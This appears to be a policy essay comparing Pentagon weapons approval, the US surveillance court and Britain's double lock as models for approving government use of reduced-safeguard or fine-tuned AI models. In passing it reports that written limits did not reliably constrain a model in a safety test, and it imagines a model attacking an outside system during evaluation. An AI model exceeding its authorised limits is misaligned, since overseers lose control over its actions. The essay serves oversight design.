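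De Mooy also reports that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. If so, the public lost access to some test results that summer and also did not get to see the rules. Two months after the White House finished the framework, Adam Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it rules out sharing them with other foreign governments.

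The companies that take part know much more. Alina Maria Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of left and right wants the White House to publish the framework, and that the preview largely left out open-source developers. Most of this criticism concerns fairness between companies and control over public releases. For example, the Center for American Progress wants judicial review and perhaps a congressional override when the government restricts a model, but neither remedy would apply when an agency quietly keeps using one.

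### How the Pentagon approves autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The Pentagon has had a policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, since November 2012. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the most recent published version, and it requires two approvals:

| Stage | Officials who must approve |
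|---|---|
| Before formal development | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Before fielding | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |

The weapon's developers need realistic tests of its hardware and software, which should give "sufficient confidence" that it works against an enemy who adapts and that it attacks only within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't stay within those limits, it must stop or get further input from its operator. The design must reduce the chance and consequences of failure, resist tampering, and give trained operators clear ways to switch functions on and off. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department's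 general counsel coordinates on a review of the weapon's legality. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review.

Two features of the directive would carry over well to AI models. The first is its two-stage approval. Officials decide once before the department commits to building the weapon, when it is still easy to refuse, and again when they have test results to read. A fine-tuning request needs the same two decisions. The second feature is the rule for modified systems. If a weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment change so much that they fall outside the earlier approval, the sponsor has to go through both stages again. Under a similar rule, an agency with permission to fine-tune a model on foreign military communications would need a new decision before it added domestic phone records.

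The directive's scope is much less helpful. It excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and anything that isn't a weapon system. It would not require approval for an AI agent that breaks into foreign networks or a model that profiles every resident of a city. Some weapons are also exempt from the senior review, including certain supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against incoming attacks. The department must record in writing any decision that a weapon is exempt, which at least gives an inspector something to check later.

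It is hard to tell how well the procedure works, because outsiders can't work out how often the signatories refuse, or whether they ever have. In March 2019, more than six years after the policy began, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review, according to DefenseScoop (2023). The department may have been cautious and built nothing that qualified, or the exemptions may have covered everything it wanted. Officials became less forthcoming after the 2023 update. One told DefenseScoop that the process had started but that he didn't know how much he could say, because it was "not unclassified".

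The directive's future is also uncertain. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and called for annual reviews after that. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would reduce the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgement. On 24 July the legal website Just Security published an argument that the directive needs clearer definitions but not a wholesale overhaul, and described the update as pending. The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement, so the 2023 version is probably still in force.

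### Reviewers inside the chain of command

Officials have good reasons to prefer reviewers from within the executive branch. These reviewers already hold clearances, so nobody has to decide whether a judge may see the details of a hacking tool. They also know the systems and the threats, and can meet at short notice. CAISI could hardly have completed 40 evaluations by May if a court had needed to learn the subject before each one. The Pentagon's three signatories, who come from policy, engineering and the military, also worry about different kinds of failure.

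The Pentagon has not always paid for expertise, though. On 14 October the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, published a study of ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on four projects told the GAO their requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The office that helps staff apply the principles had permission to hire ten people in 2023. By February 2026 it had filled three of those posts, and the department was unlikely to fill the rest.

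The sample is small, the officials were reporting on their own work, and some projects were at an early stage. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. The GAO was studying guidance from a 2021 memo, which has less force than Directive 3000.09. Still, it is difficult to argue that expertise is the main advantage of internal review when seven of the ten teams lacked relevant experts.

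On 28 September Hegseth signed a memo on approvals for counter-drone systems. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and lawyers should finish a weapons review within ten days of receiving the information they need. Anyone who rejects a request must send a signed explanation to a joint task force, and if an approver doesn't answer within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office. Most of this is sensible for drones that may attack a base tonight, but ExecutiveGov mentions no signed explanation for approvals. An official who has to justify every refusal to people who want faster approvals will probably refuse less often. If the department used the same procedure for reduced-safeguard models, it should require reasons for approvals as well as refusals.

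The deeper problem is that the reviewer and the requester usually have the same boss. An under secretary can turn down a badly tested weapon from a junior programme manager and expect the secretary's support. Turning down the secretary's favourite project takes far more courage, and a president who wants the project can replace both officials. Requiring three signatures helps guard against carelessness and against one ambitious official, but it offers much less protection if the order comes from the top, which is the main concern of Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups.

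The president can also abolish the review. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that NSPM-11 rescinded the Biden administration's framework for AI in national security. According to the Small Wars Journal, the new memorandum kept language on human accountability and civil liberties but dropped requirements for several layers of review before deployment. The administration said "undue bureaucracy" had slowed adoption, made the military dependent on single suppliers and kept advanced tools from the people who needed them. Some of those complaints may be fair. Biden had created the safeguards by presidential action, so Trump could remove them the same way, without a vote in Congress. A later president could restore them just as quickly, but by then agencies might have spent years building their work around models that nobody had reviewed.

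## The US surveillance court as a model

A president can dismiss an under secretary for refusing a request, but not a federal judge. Since 1978 the US government has needed approval from a judge on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) for most national security wiretaps inside the country. The court meets in secret and normally hears only from the government.

Congress created the court after decades in which presidents had authorised national security wiretaps on their own. In 1972 the Supreme Court required warrants for wiretaps against domestic groups, but did not decide whether they were also needed for foreign powers and their agents. A Senate committee led by Frank Church then documented years of spying by the FBI, CIA and NSA on Americans, including Martin Luther King and opponents of the Vietnam War. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) let the wiretaps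 stay secret but required a judge to approve them.

### From the agency to the judge

The Chief Justice of the United States picks the court's 11 members from sitting federal district judges, for terms of up to seven years. They serve part-time, each taking week-long turns on duty. One person therefore chooses the whole court, although a president has already nominated every candidate and the Senate has confirmed them.

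An application to monitor one target normally goes through five steps:

1. An agency, often the FBI, gathers the facts, and Justice Department lawyers draft the application. A senior official certifies that ordinary investigation could not reasonably obtain the information, and the attorney general or a deputy signs off.
2. The department sends FISC a proposed version at least seven days before it wants a ruling. Court staff don't reveal who the duty judge will be until that deadline has passed, so the government can't pick a sympathetic one.
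3. A lawyer on the court's staff questions the department and writes the judge an analysis of the application's weaknesses.
4. The judge signals what will happen: approval, conditions, a hearing, a demand for more facts, or refusal. The department can then revise the application, withdraw it or file it in final form.
5. The judge approves, changes or denies the final version, and gives written reasons for a denial.

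The judge must find probable cause, which means enough facts for a reasonable person to believe something, well short of proof. According to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that coordinates US intelligence agencies, the facts must support the belief that the target is a foreign power or its agent, a category that includes international terrorist groups, and is using, or about to use, the phone or account in question. A judge can't treat an American as a foreign agent solely because of speech or other activity that the First Amendment protects.

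The target takes no part in this hearing, since a warning would defeat the purpose of the surveillance. Judges also issue ordinary search warrants without hearing from the target, but a defendant can often challenge the warrant later, at trial. Few FISA targets get that chance. In 2025 the government gave notice in only six criminal proceedings that it intended to use certain FISA information.

In an emergency the attorney general can start surveillance immediately, but must tell a judge and file an application within seven days. If the judge refuses, the surveillance stops and the government generally can't use what it collected, except where someone's life is at risk. An emergency route for AI access could work the same way, although a refusal wouldn't undo what an agency had already learned from a week of using a hacking model.

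The government can appeal a refusal to a three-judge Court of Review and then to the Supreme Court. Targets can't appeal orders they don't know about, but companies can challenge orders that require their help. Yahoo refused to comply with one in 2007 and lost in court. In 2022 an unnamed company persuaded FISC to narrow an order, and the Court of Review upheld that decision in 2023. Congress then widened the definition of companies that must assist. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) describes this change as a repair to an unexpectedly narrow ruling.

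The court can also appoint outside advisers, called amici curiae, who hold security clearances and are experts in surveillance law or the technology involved. The judge must appoint one when an application raises a new or significant legal question, unless the judge finds it inappropriate. In 2024 the two surveillance courts made seven such appointments, of five people, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. FISC received 352 applications that year, so most were reviewed without an outside adviser. The court says this is because most applications involve settled law and known technologies, which would not be true of the first requests for a reduced-safeguard model.

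### Section 702: approving the rules instead of the targets

Under Section 702 of FISA, which Congress added in 2008, the FISC approves surveillance programmes rather than individual targets. The section lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad through American phone, email and cloud companies. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify categories of intelligence, such as counterterrorism. They also submit procedures for choosing targets, searching the collected messages, and limiting what agencies keep and share about Americans. Once a year a FISC judge decides whether the certifications and procedures comply with the statute and with the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches.

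Programme approval covers far more people than individual orders do. Individual orders for electronic surveillance targeted between 500 and 999 people in 2025, according to the Department of Justice (2026). Section 702 had an estimated 349,823 targets that year, and it also captures messages that Americans send to those targets.

Review of these programmes is slower and more thorough than the weekly work. The government files a draft about a month ahead, several staff lawyers read it, and the law presumes that an amicus will take part. If the judge finds a defect, the government must fix it within 30 days or stop. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, judges have found such defects three times and have made substantive changes to every Section 702 application since 2015. *The Government Surveillance Reform Act* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) states that the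 court has never rejected a certification outright. That appears to be wrong, because ODNI lists a denial of a counternarcotics certification in February 2025, seven weeks before the court approved one.

The weak point is what agencies do after approval. The FBI may search the collected messages for a named American without a warrant. Locke Step's opinion blog *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* describes a FISC opinion from April 2022 that counted more than 278,000 improper searches, including some on protesters and on 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. Since Congress tightened the rules in 2024, FBI staff must write a justification and get approval before searching for an American, and the Justice Department must audit every such search within 180 days. The FBI reported 7,413 of these searches in 2025, down from about 57,000 in 2023.

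Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, a day after the House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198. Collection has continued because the court renewed its approval in March and the law lets each approval run its full year, until 17 March 2027. Companies must still hand over data, as McDaniel (2026) explained in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the intelligence director, Jay Clayton, has since testified that the volume collected has not fallen substantially. The administration wants Congress to restore the law. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that by 18 November Congress had not decided whether to do so through the annual defence bill, and reformers were still demanding a warrant before any search for an American's messages. The court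 can still issue individual wiretap orders, because that power does not depend on Section 702.

A statute on AI access would need to specify whether an approval remains valid after the law behind it expires. A legislature can end phone taps that continue for a year under an old approval, but if an agency still holds a model's weights when the law expires, someone has to make it delete them.

### When the tool changes and the approval stays the same

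A dispute over a filter menu suggests how new software can avoid the court's review. The menu let analysts run a broad search and then narrow the results to particular people, some of them Americans. Agencies did not at first count the narrowing as a separate search, so they reached Americans' messages without the required justification or record. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* notes that those searches were also left out of the audits and the annual count. The fall from 57,000 to 7,413 may be partly due to what agencies counted.

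On 17 March 2026 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) reportedly ruled that filtering results to one American's messages is a search of that person, and ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters. It still approved another year of collection. The opinion is secret, so all public accounts are second-hand, and they differ on the government's response. The Volokh Conspiracy reports, citing a privacy board's staff study, that the Justice Department now agrees that filtering counts as a search. According to other reports, the department is appealing. The law required the government to publish the opinion or a summary by 13 September, but it had not done so by late October, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*.

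A language model could weaken the rules much further than a menu did. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* works through three of them:

- **Searching.** The safeguards apply when someone types an American's name, email address or other identifier. A model matches meaning, so an analyst could ask who is organising a protest and get a name that nobody typed, from messages that never use the word "protest".
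- **Masking.** Intelligence reports replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1", and an analyst who wants the name must file a request. A model that reads enough reports together may be able to work out who the person is, without any request on record.
- **Deletion.** Agencies must delete most unreviewed material about Americans after five years unless a senior official decides in writing that it has intelligence value. A model can draft thousands of these justifications, far more than the official could read with any care.

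The article argues for reform and gives no evidence that agencies use models in these ways. Its reasoning about searches is still persuasive, because the filter had already caused a smaller version of the same problem. It also notes that agencies collect data abroad under Executive Order 12333 without judicial supervision, and probably in much larger quantities.

The common cause is that judges approve the collection of messages. An agency that already holds them lawfully can usually analyse them with whatever software it likes, and it doesn't have to return to court just because it adopts a new model. FISC has some control over analysis, since it reviews the search procedures every year and could refuse any that ignore language models. If it has considered the question, its analysis is classified.

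A bipartisan bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, would require a warrant for all access to Americans' communications in the Section 702 database, with exceptions for emergencies and consent. That would close the gap for an officer looking for one person. It is less clear whether a warrant would be required when a model processes a million messages to write a one-page summary, because that depends on whether this processing counts as "access". An agency should need approval before connecting a high-risk model to stored data, regardless of when or how it obtained the data.

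### Is the court a rubber stamp?

The Washington Times (2018) reported that FISC rejected only 21 applications in roughly its first 40 years, a record that earned it a reputation as a rubber stamp. In 2017 it denied 26 in full and 50 in part. Some of that increase may reflect a change in counting, because the courts now publish figures that include proposed applications, while the older official figures covered only final ones. The older figures therefore left out any proposal the government withdrew after a judge signaled a refusal.

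The two counting methods still produce very different results. For 2025, the Justice Department counted 254 final applications for electronic surveillance or physical search, and the court modified eight of them, about 3%. The table gives the courts' figures for the same kind of application, counted from the proposal stage.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed applications | 308 | 257 |
| Granted without substantive change | 228 | 157 |
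| Modified | 64 | 82 |
| Denied in part | 15 | 15 |
| Denied in full | 0 | 3 |
| Share modified or denied | 26% | 39% |

One 2024 application was still pending at the end of the year, so the 26% is a share of the 307 that the court decided.

James Boasberg, who served on the court from 2014 to 2021 and was its presiding judge, rejected the charge that it is a rubber stamp at a conference on 30 March 2026. He said judges require the government to modify about 20% of applications, MLex (2026) reported. That is close to the 2024 figure for modifications alone and well below the 2025 figure. He also said judges ask questions such as how the government knows that the target, "as opposed to his wife", will use a computer.

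The court changed or refused 100 of 257 applications, which disproves the charge that it approves them without reading them. The figures are much weaker evidence that it reads them well. A modification can be a new reporting duty or a shorter time limit that leaves the surveillance otherwise as planned. The counts leave out cases where the government only added facts to satisfy the judge, and no statistic covers the weak requests that lawyers never sent. The rise in 2025 could reflect stricter judges or sloppier applications. Most importantly, an order that a judge grants on false information counts as an ordinary approval.

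### The Carter Page applications

Carter Page had advised Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. Between October 2016 and June 2017, the FBI obtained four successive FISA orders, each from a different judge, to monitor him as a suspected Russian agent. In December 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general reported 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications, seven in the first and ten more in the renewals.

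The FBI had not told the court that Page had been an approved contact of the CIA and had told the agency about some of his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. The applications also relied on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer. When Steele's main source contradicted parts of those reports, the FBI did not tell the court. One FBI lawyer altered an email to say that Page was "not a source", and later pleaded guilty to a crime. The inspector general found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias motivated the decision to seek the orders, but he also received no satisfactory explanation for the errors. The department later conceded that two of the four orders were not valid, according to The Western Journal's *DOJ Reportedly Appealing Ruling That Limits Feds' Ability* (2026).

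The judges missed these problems because most were omissions from the applications. A staff lawyer can check whether the stated facts meet the legal test, but can't notice that a document is missing when only the FBI has it. Page would have mentioned his contact with the CIA immediately if anyone had been able to ask him. Since 2001, the FBI had followed an accuracy procedure that requires a file with support for each factual statement, but such a file doesn't show what the statements omit. Renewals didn't help much either, because each new judge received an account that a colleague had already accepted.

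FISC responded with two orders. On 17 December 2019 it told the government to explain how it would make FBI applications accurate. On 5 March 2020 it barred officials under disciplinary or criminal review for their FISA work from preparing applications, among other measures. That month the inspector general also reported on a sample of 29 other applications. He found apparent errors or poorly supported facts in all 25 that he could check, though the Justice Department later judged only a handful of these problems to be material.

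Congress made more changes in 2024. The government must now certify that each application is accurate and complete, and must include information that might clear the target. The same judge must generally handle every extension of an order against an American, and a lawyer appointed by the court must review certain applications. Officials who deliberately mislead the court face dismissal or suspension without pay. These changes are improvements, but the judge still depends on the applicant to disclose information that weakens the application.

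Locke Step draws a more favourable lesson from the affair. Investigators could count 17 errors because officials had made their case in writing, whereas an FBI search under Section 702 may leave only a log entry. This is a good argument for prior review, even by a judge who can be fooled, because the written application gives a later auditor claims to check against the facts.

An AI access court would face the same problem with test results. An agency could report the evaluation in which its model stayed within limits and omit the one in which it attacked an outside system. The reviewer would need either the complete test records or a tester independent of the agency, as well as an amicus whose job is to argue against approval.

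### Which parts would suit an AI court

FISC's approach to secrecy would carry over easily to AI. Its judges, staff and amici have handled highly classified material for decades, which largely answers the objection that outsiders can't be trusted with the details of an AI model capable of hacking. The overdue March opinion shows a risk, though, because meeting the publication deadline depends on the same officials whom the ruling criticises. An AI statute could let the court itself release a summary if those officials miss the deadline.

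The court's independence would carry over to AI review too, since the president can't remove its judges or choose who joins it. Expertise would be harder to provide, because FISC decided about five ordinary surveillance applications a week in 2025, which doesn't leave a duty judge time to learn to read model evaluations. AI requests would fit the slower Section 702 track better, with a month of preliminary questions and a technical adviser in every case. Britain gives its surveillance commissioners standing technical advisers, which may work better than recruiting experts case by case.

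The court's most useful feature to copy may be its binding orders. A phone company must help the agency if it receives an order and has good reason to refuse if it doesn't, so the court controls the agency's access to that help. Congress could give a court the same control over AI by forbidding suppliers to deliver a reduced-safeguard or specially fine-tuned model to an agency without a court order. The supplier would then only have to check that the order exists, rather than judge the agency's plans as Anthropic tried to do. This works only while the supplier holds the weights. If it doesn't, the court has to bind the agency directly.

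FISC can also attach conditions and require a report on every known breach. It can limit or end an authority that an agency abuses. For an AI system, software could send some of those reports to the court automatically.

### A legal test to replace probable cause

To find probable cause, a judge must decide whether the facts about one person justify intruding on that person. A general-purpose model has no such target, so a judge cannot use facts about one person or institution to decide whether the agency should have it.

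FISA contains other requirements that transfer better, such as the certificate that ordinary methods won't work and the limits on keeping data. A test for AI access could build on those and ask four questions:

1. **Authority.** Does a statute positively authorise this agency to do this work, with these users and this data?
2. **Necessity.** Has the agency shown, with test results, that the ordinary model or a less dangerous version can't do the job?
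3. **Control.** Is there good evidence that technical limits will keep both the model and its users within the approved purpose?
4. **Proportion.** Does the expected benefit justify the likely harm to other people, including the harm if someone steals or misuses the model?

Suppose an agency wants a hacking model with its filters off to find weaknesses in government networks. Its authority to do this is probably clear. To show necessity, the agency could run the public model on a sample network and identify which weaknesses it refused to look for. The judge should be stricter about control, because written limits did not reliably constrain GPT-6 Astra in AISI's test. Running the model on a network with no route to the internet might constrain it more reliably. The judge could then approve the model for three months on that network and require a new application for any other use.

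Suppose a police force wants to fine-tune a model on ten years of phone records to predict who will attend protests. An "any lawful use" rule might allow this, but under the authority question the force would have to point to a law that permits the project, and it probably could not. Even if a legislature had passed such a law, the judge would still have to consider whether the project is necessary and proportionate and whether the law is constitutional.

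Judges regularly answer questions like the first two. Control depends on technical evidence, which courts can handle with help. Proportion is the difficult question, because a judge can weigh an intrusion on privacy but has no special ability to estimate whether a cyber weapon will deter an enemy or how likely a foreign service is to steal it. Congress could reduce the difficulty by writing some of the answers into law, for example by banning certain uses and naming others that need only programme approval.

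### Can federal judges decide such requests?

Article III of the US Constitution lets federal courts decide only "cases" and "controversies", meaning real legal disputes. Since 1793 the Supreme Court has refused to give the executive legal advice. When an agency asks a judge to approve access to an AI model and nobody opposes it, the request may look more like a licence application than a lawsuit.

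The same objection applies to FISC, and lower courts have repeatedly rejected it. Judges have issued search warrants after one-sided hearings since the country's early days. A warrant decision applies law to facts, binds the government and affects the rights of someone who may be able to challenge it later. Section 702 is the more relevant comparison because the judge reviews procedures with no named target. In *United States v. Muhtorov* (2021), a federal appeals court held that FISC still decides a case or controversy in those reviews. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so the question remains unsettled nationally.

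*Muhtorov* would best support an AI court when a request involves Americans' data. A judge who decides whether an agency may run a model over stored messages applies the Fourth Amendment, much as FISC does when it reviews search procedures. A request to use a model to attack a foreign army's computers is much further from that precedent. It may raise no question about anyone's constitutional rights, and the president would argue that the commander-in-chief chooses the weapons.

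Congress could design the court to make it more likely to survive a constitutional challenge. The statute should give judges a legal standard to apply, because a general instruction to decide what is wise would invite them to make policy. The executive must not be able to revise the court's decisions. In 1792, federal judges objected to ruling on veterans' pensions because the secretary of war could overturn the result. Letting a supplier oppose a request in court, as Yahoo did, would also help, because the case would then have two real parties. Appointing an amicus would improve the argument but would not turn an application into a dispute, because an amicus has no stake in the outcome.

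Requests involving Americans' data or rights could sensibly go to federal judges, and foreign cyber and military requests to an independent commission outside the courts. The commission could weigh strategic risks without having to treat them as legal questions. However, its members would lack a judge's protection from dismissal, and a president who wanted access to a particular model might claim the power to replace them.

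## The British double lock and its technical advisers

In Britain, a minister and a judge must both agree before an agency can intercept someone's messages, an arrangement known as the double lock. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the minister decides whether to issue a warrant, and the judge, called a judicial commissioner, then decides whether to approve it.

The commissioners are current or former senior judges. The prime minister appoints them for three-year terms and can't normally dismiss one without a vote in both Houses of Parliament. Brian Leveson, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, leads them, and his office (IPCO) also inspects how agencies use their powers. Britain has no equivalent of the American "case or controversy" rule, so Parliament could let the commissioners make decisions about AI models without the constitutional doubts a US court would face.

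### From application to refusal

A warrant to intercept one target's communications goes through these steps:

1. The head of an agency such as MI5, or an official acting for them, applies to a secretary of state and explains why the agency needs the interception.
2. The minister decides whether it is necessary for national security, for preventing or detecting serious crime, or for economic interests tied to national security. The minister must also find it proportionate to its aim, and consider whether something less intrusive would work.
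3. A judicial commissioner reviews the minister's conclusions on necessity and proportionality.
4. The commissioner approves the warrant or refuses it with written reasons. After a refusal, the minister can ask Leveson to decide instead. The Act provides no appeal beyond him.
5. An approved warrant lasts six months, and a renewal has to pass both locks again.

In an urgent case, the minister can issue the warrant immediately, but a commissioner must rule on it by the end of the third working day after issue. If the commissioner refuses, the agency must stop as soon as it can, and the commissioner can order it to destroy what it collected.

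The commissioner tests the minister's conclusions by the principles of judicial review, which courts use to decide whether a public body acted lawfully, and doesn't decide afresh whether the surveillance is a good idea. Courts look harder at proportionality when privacy rights are at stake, and the Act tells commissioners to take enough care to protect privacy. Critics of the bill therefore slightly overstated the problem when they complained that this review would catch only irrational decisions.

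This division of labour would suit AI requests fairly well. A minister could judge whether a hacking model is worth its strategic risks, and the commissioner could check whether the law and the evidence support that judgement. The arrangement is weaker for police hacking because a chief constable takes the minister's place, so the requester and the first approver belong to the same force.

IPCO authorised more than 300,000 applications and warrants in 2024 (IPCO, *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024*, 2025). Most of these were requests for communications data, which covers who contacted whom and when but not what they said. IPCO's staff can approve such requests without a minister, so we can learn little about the double lock from the total. Jarvis said in November 2026 that more than 350,000 requests for communications data alone were authorised in 2025 (*Security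 Minister speech at the IPCO Conference*, 2026). Applications for warrants stayed roughly level between 2022 and 2024.

IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* (2025) reports just under 360,000 authorisations for 2023 and, as in previous years, few refusals by commissioners. A low refusal rate is as hard to interpret here as it is for the American court, and Britain has one more innocent explanation, which is that ministers may reject weak requests before a commissioner sees them. Jarvis told the conference that the commissioner is "no rubber stamp", but he is a minister in the Home Office, which sponsors IPCO and is subject to its oversight.

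### What the European court required

The European Court of Human Rights set a standard for this kind of review in *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom*, which its Grand Chamber decided in May 2021. Campaign groups and journalists had challenged GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, over its bulk interception of international communications. The court accepted that a state may intercept in bulk, but it required "end-to-end safeguards":

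- A body independent of the executive must authorise the operation at the outset, when the agency defines its purpose and scope. The body doesn't have to be a court.
- While the operation runs, the agency must assess at each stage whether its actions are necessary and proportionate, under independent supervision.
- Afterwards, an independent body must be able to review what happened. People who suspect that an agency intercepted their messages need an effective way to complain, even if nobody has notified them.

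Britain's old law did not meet this standard. A secretary of state authorised the warrants without independent approval. Agencies did not have to state the categories of search terms in their applications or get prior internal approval for search terms tied to an identifiable person. The court found that the law breached the right to privacy, and that it also breached freedom of expression because it did too little to protect journalists' confidential material. Parliament had already replaced the law by then, and the court did not rule on the double lock.

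The judgment is about intercepted messages and does not rule on AI, but the court reasoned that the intrusion grows as an agency goes from collecting messages to searching them, and then to reading and using them. Fine-tuning a model on those messages looks like another step in that sequence. If so, an approval that considered only the collection would be out of date by the time training began. The requirement for review afterwards would also matter, because people wrongly flagged by a tuned model need somewhere to complain. In Britain that is the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears claims that agencies have misused covert powers.

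### Does a model need a warrant?

The Investigatory Powers Act requires warrants for particular acts, such as interception and hacking. It does not require a warrant to acquire or fine-tune an AI model, and it leaves the choice of software to the agency.

| What the agency does | Does the Act require a warrant? |
|---|---|
| Buys or licenses a model, with or without safeguards | No |
| Fine-tunes a model on invented or non-personal data | No |
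| Intercepts messages to use as training data | Yes, for the interception |
| Keeps a bulk personal dataset and trains on it (intelligence agencies) | Generally yes, for the dataset |
| Runs a new model on material it already holds | Not for the model, but the terms on which it holds the material still apply |
| Uses a model to hack a device | Usually, for the hacking, though a minister alone can authorise some operations abroad under an older law |

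A bulk personal dataset is a collection of records about many people, most of whom are of no interest to the agency. A commissioner reviewing a warrant for such a dataset could ask about training and refuse approval if the answers are poor, which gives some indirect control over fine-tuning. In 2024 Parliament loosened the rules for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. A commissioner can now approve a whole category of these datasets, and an agency can then add to it without returning to the commissioner each time. One argument for this programme approval was that the agencies wanted to train models on public data.

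The dataset rules bind only the intelligence agencies. A police force that wanted to use phone records to predict who would protest would need authorisation to obtain the records, but the Act would not require another approval to train a model on them. Data protection and human rights law might well make the project unlawful, but neither would require a judicial commissioner to review the plan in advance.

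The law is less clear on whether a tuned model can itself be a dataset. Models sometimes reproduce records from their training data, so an agency that deleted the records but kept the model might still hold personal data that requires a warrant. No British court appears to have decided this.

IPCO has described its role in similar terms. In its spring 2025 newsletter, IPCO (2025) limited its interest in AI to public authorities' use of it alongside investigatory powers. According to its *Policy Documents*, IPCO mainly wants to understand whether AI lets authorities investigate more people and how it changes the intrusion on privacy. Inspectors now use a framework to identify AI cases that fall within IPCO's oversight. This focus is sensible for a surveillance regulator, but it means an agency could have a reduced-safeguard model for months before anyone at IPCO had reason to ask about it.

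### The Technology Advisory Panel

The 2016 Act gives the commissioners a standing group of experts, the Technology Advisory Panel. Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers* profiled its six members in 2025. Three were academics, including the chair, computer scientist Muffy Calder, and the others came from the defence industry or the intelligence services. Members advise commissioners on technical questions, join inspections and look out for new technologies. IPCO, which oversees about 600 public authorities, contracts each member for 20 days a year, or 120 days in total. Calder says she works more than her 20 days.

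Even a little technical advice can help a commissioner. In 2019, a panel member advised a commissioner before the commissioner approved two notices requiring telecoms companies to retain records of internet connections. Calder says the panel made a significant difference by explaining fine points such as where a web address ends and the page's content begins. A commissioner who had to judge whether an AI model could leave its test network would need similar help.

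The panel has also attended inspections of the procedure GCHQ and other agencies use to decide whether to report a software flaw to its maker or keep it for hacking. IPCO took formal responsibility for overseeing that procedure in December 2022. The American order on early access leaves open what testers should do with flaws they find. Britain at least has a procedure for deciding and an outside inspector, though a model that finds hundreds of flaws would put much more strain on both.

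However, commissioners can decide without asking the panel. Computer Weekly understood that Leveson did not consult the panel before approving a January 2025 order against Apple. Apple then withdrew its Advanced Data Protection service from the UK. IPCO will neither confirm nor deny that the order exists. A statute on AI access could require commissioners to take technical advice on every new capability, where that advice matters most.

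Critics say the panel is too close to the agencies it helps to oversee. At least two of its members had worked at GCHQ, and the panel recruits by invitation. Some of this closeness is hard to avoid, because members need the highest security clearance and few outsiders have seen these systems. Members declare their interests on IPCO's website, but according to IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel*, much of their advice is too sensitive to publish and Leveson decides what the public sees. Ian Brown, a consultant on internet regulation, wants more openness about the advice and what commissioners did with it. He suggests members could appear before Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, in private if necessary.

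The panel also has a legal power to make organisations hand over documents and information, but has never used it. Calder told Computer Weekly that the panel works through trust and that more formality would gain nothing. A cooperative agency will explain much more than a hostile one, but it can still be wrong, as IPCO found with MI5.

### The panel's questions about AI

The Technology Advisory Panel's *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025) lists questions for each of four stages in a model's life. The panel developed it with experts from the Alan Turing Institute (IPCO, 2025). It has no legal force, and it isn't IPCO policy or the test of proportionality under the 2016 Act. Some questions won't apply to every model, and the panel says there are "no correct or incorrect answers". An agency therefore can't fail the assessment, but a commissioner could still learn a lot from a poor answer.

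At the concept stage, the panel first considers whether the capability is new, a step change in scale or a minor improvement. The agency should then explain why it needs AI when simpler rules might do, and why the past is a good guide to future behaviour. It should also consider the harm from false alarms and missed cases, the biases it can't avoid and the communities they affect. Someone has to be responsible for deciding how often to retrain and test the model, and for checking that this is done.

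More intrusion during training might reduce intrusion later. For example, a model trained on real messages could pick out the few relevant ones, so that analysts read fewer innocent people's mail. But the people whose messages were used in training would definitely be intruded on, for an uncertain benefit to others. An agency that wants more data will also find it easy to claim that later intrusion will fall, so a commissioner should ask for test results.

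Most of the development questions concern data. The panel asks what sensitive facts the data contains or would allow someone to infer, whether the agency could use less of it, where it came from, and who vouches for it. It also asks how the agency controls access, when it deletes the data, and whether protected groups suffer more intrusion than the purpose requires. The agency should also justify the statistical measures it uses in testing and disclose any manual interventions in training. The answers should be in the warrant papers and the model card, the developers' description of the model and its tests.

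The panel's only question about fine-tuning is whether doing it in-house could leak data to an outside supplier, which is a real danger if the supplier hosts the model. The panel doesn't ask whether fine-tuning has weakened the model's safeguards or given it skills that nobody requested.

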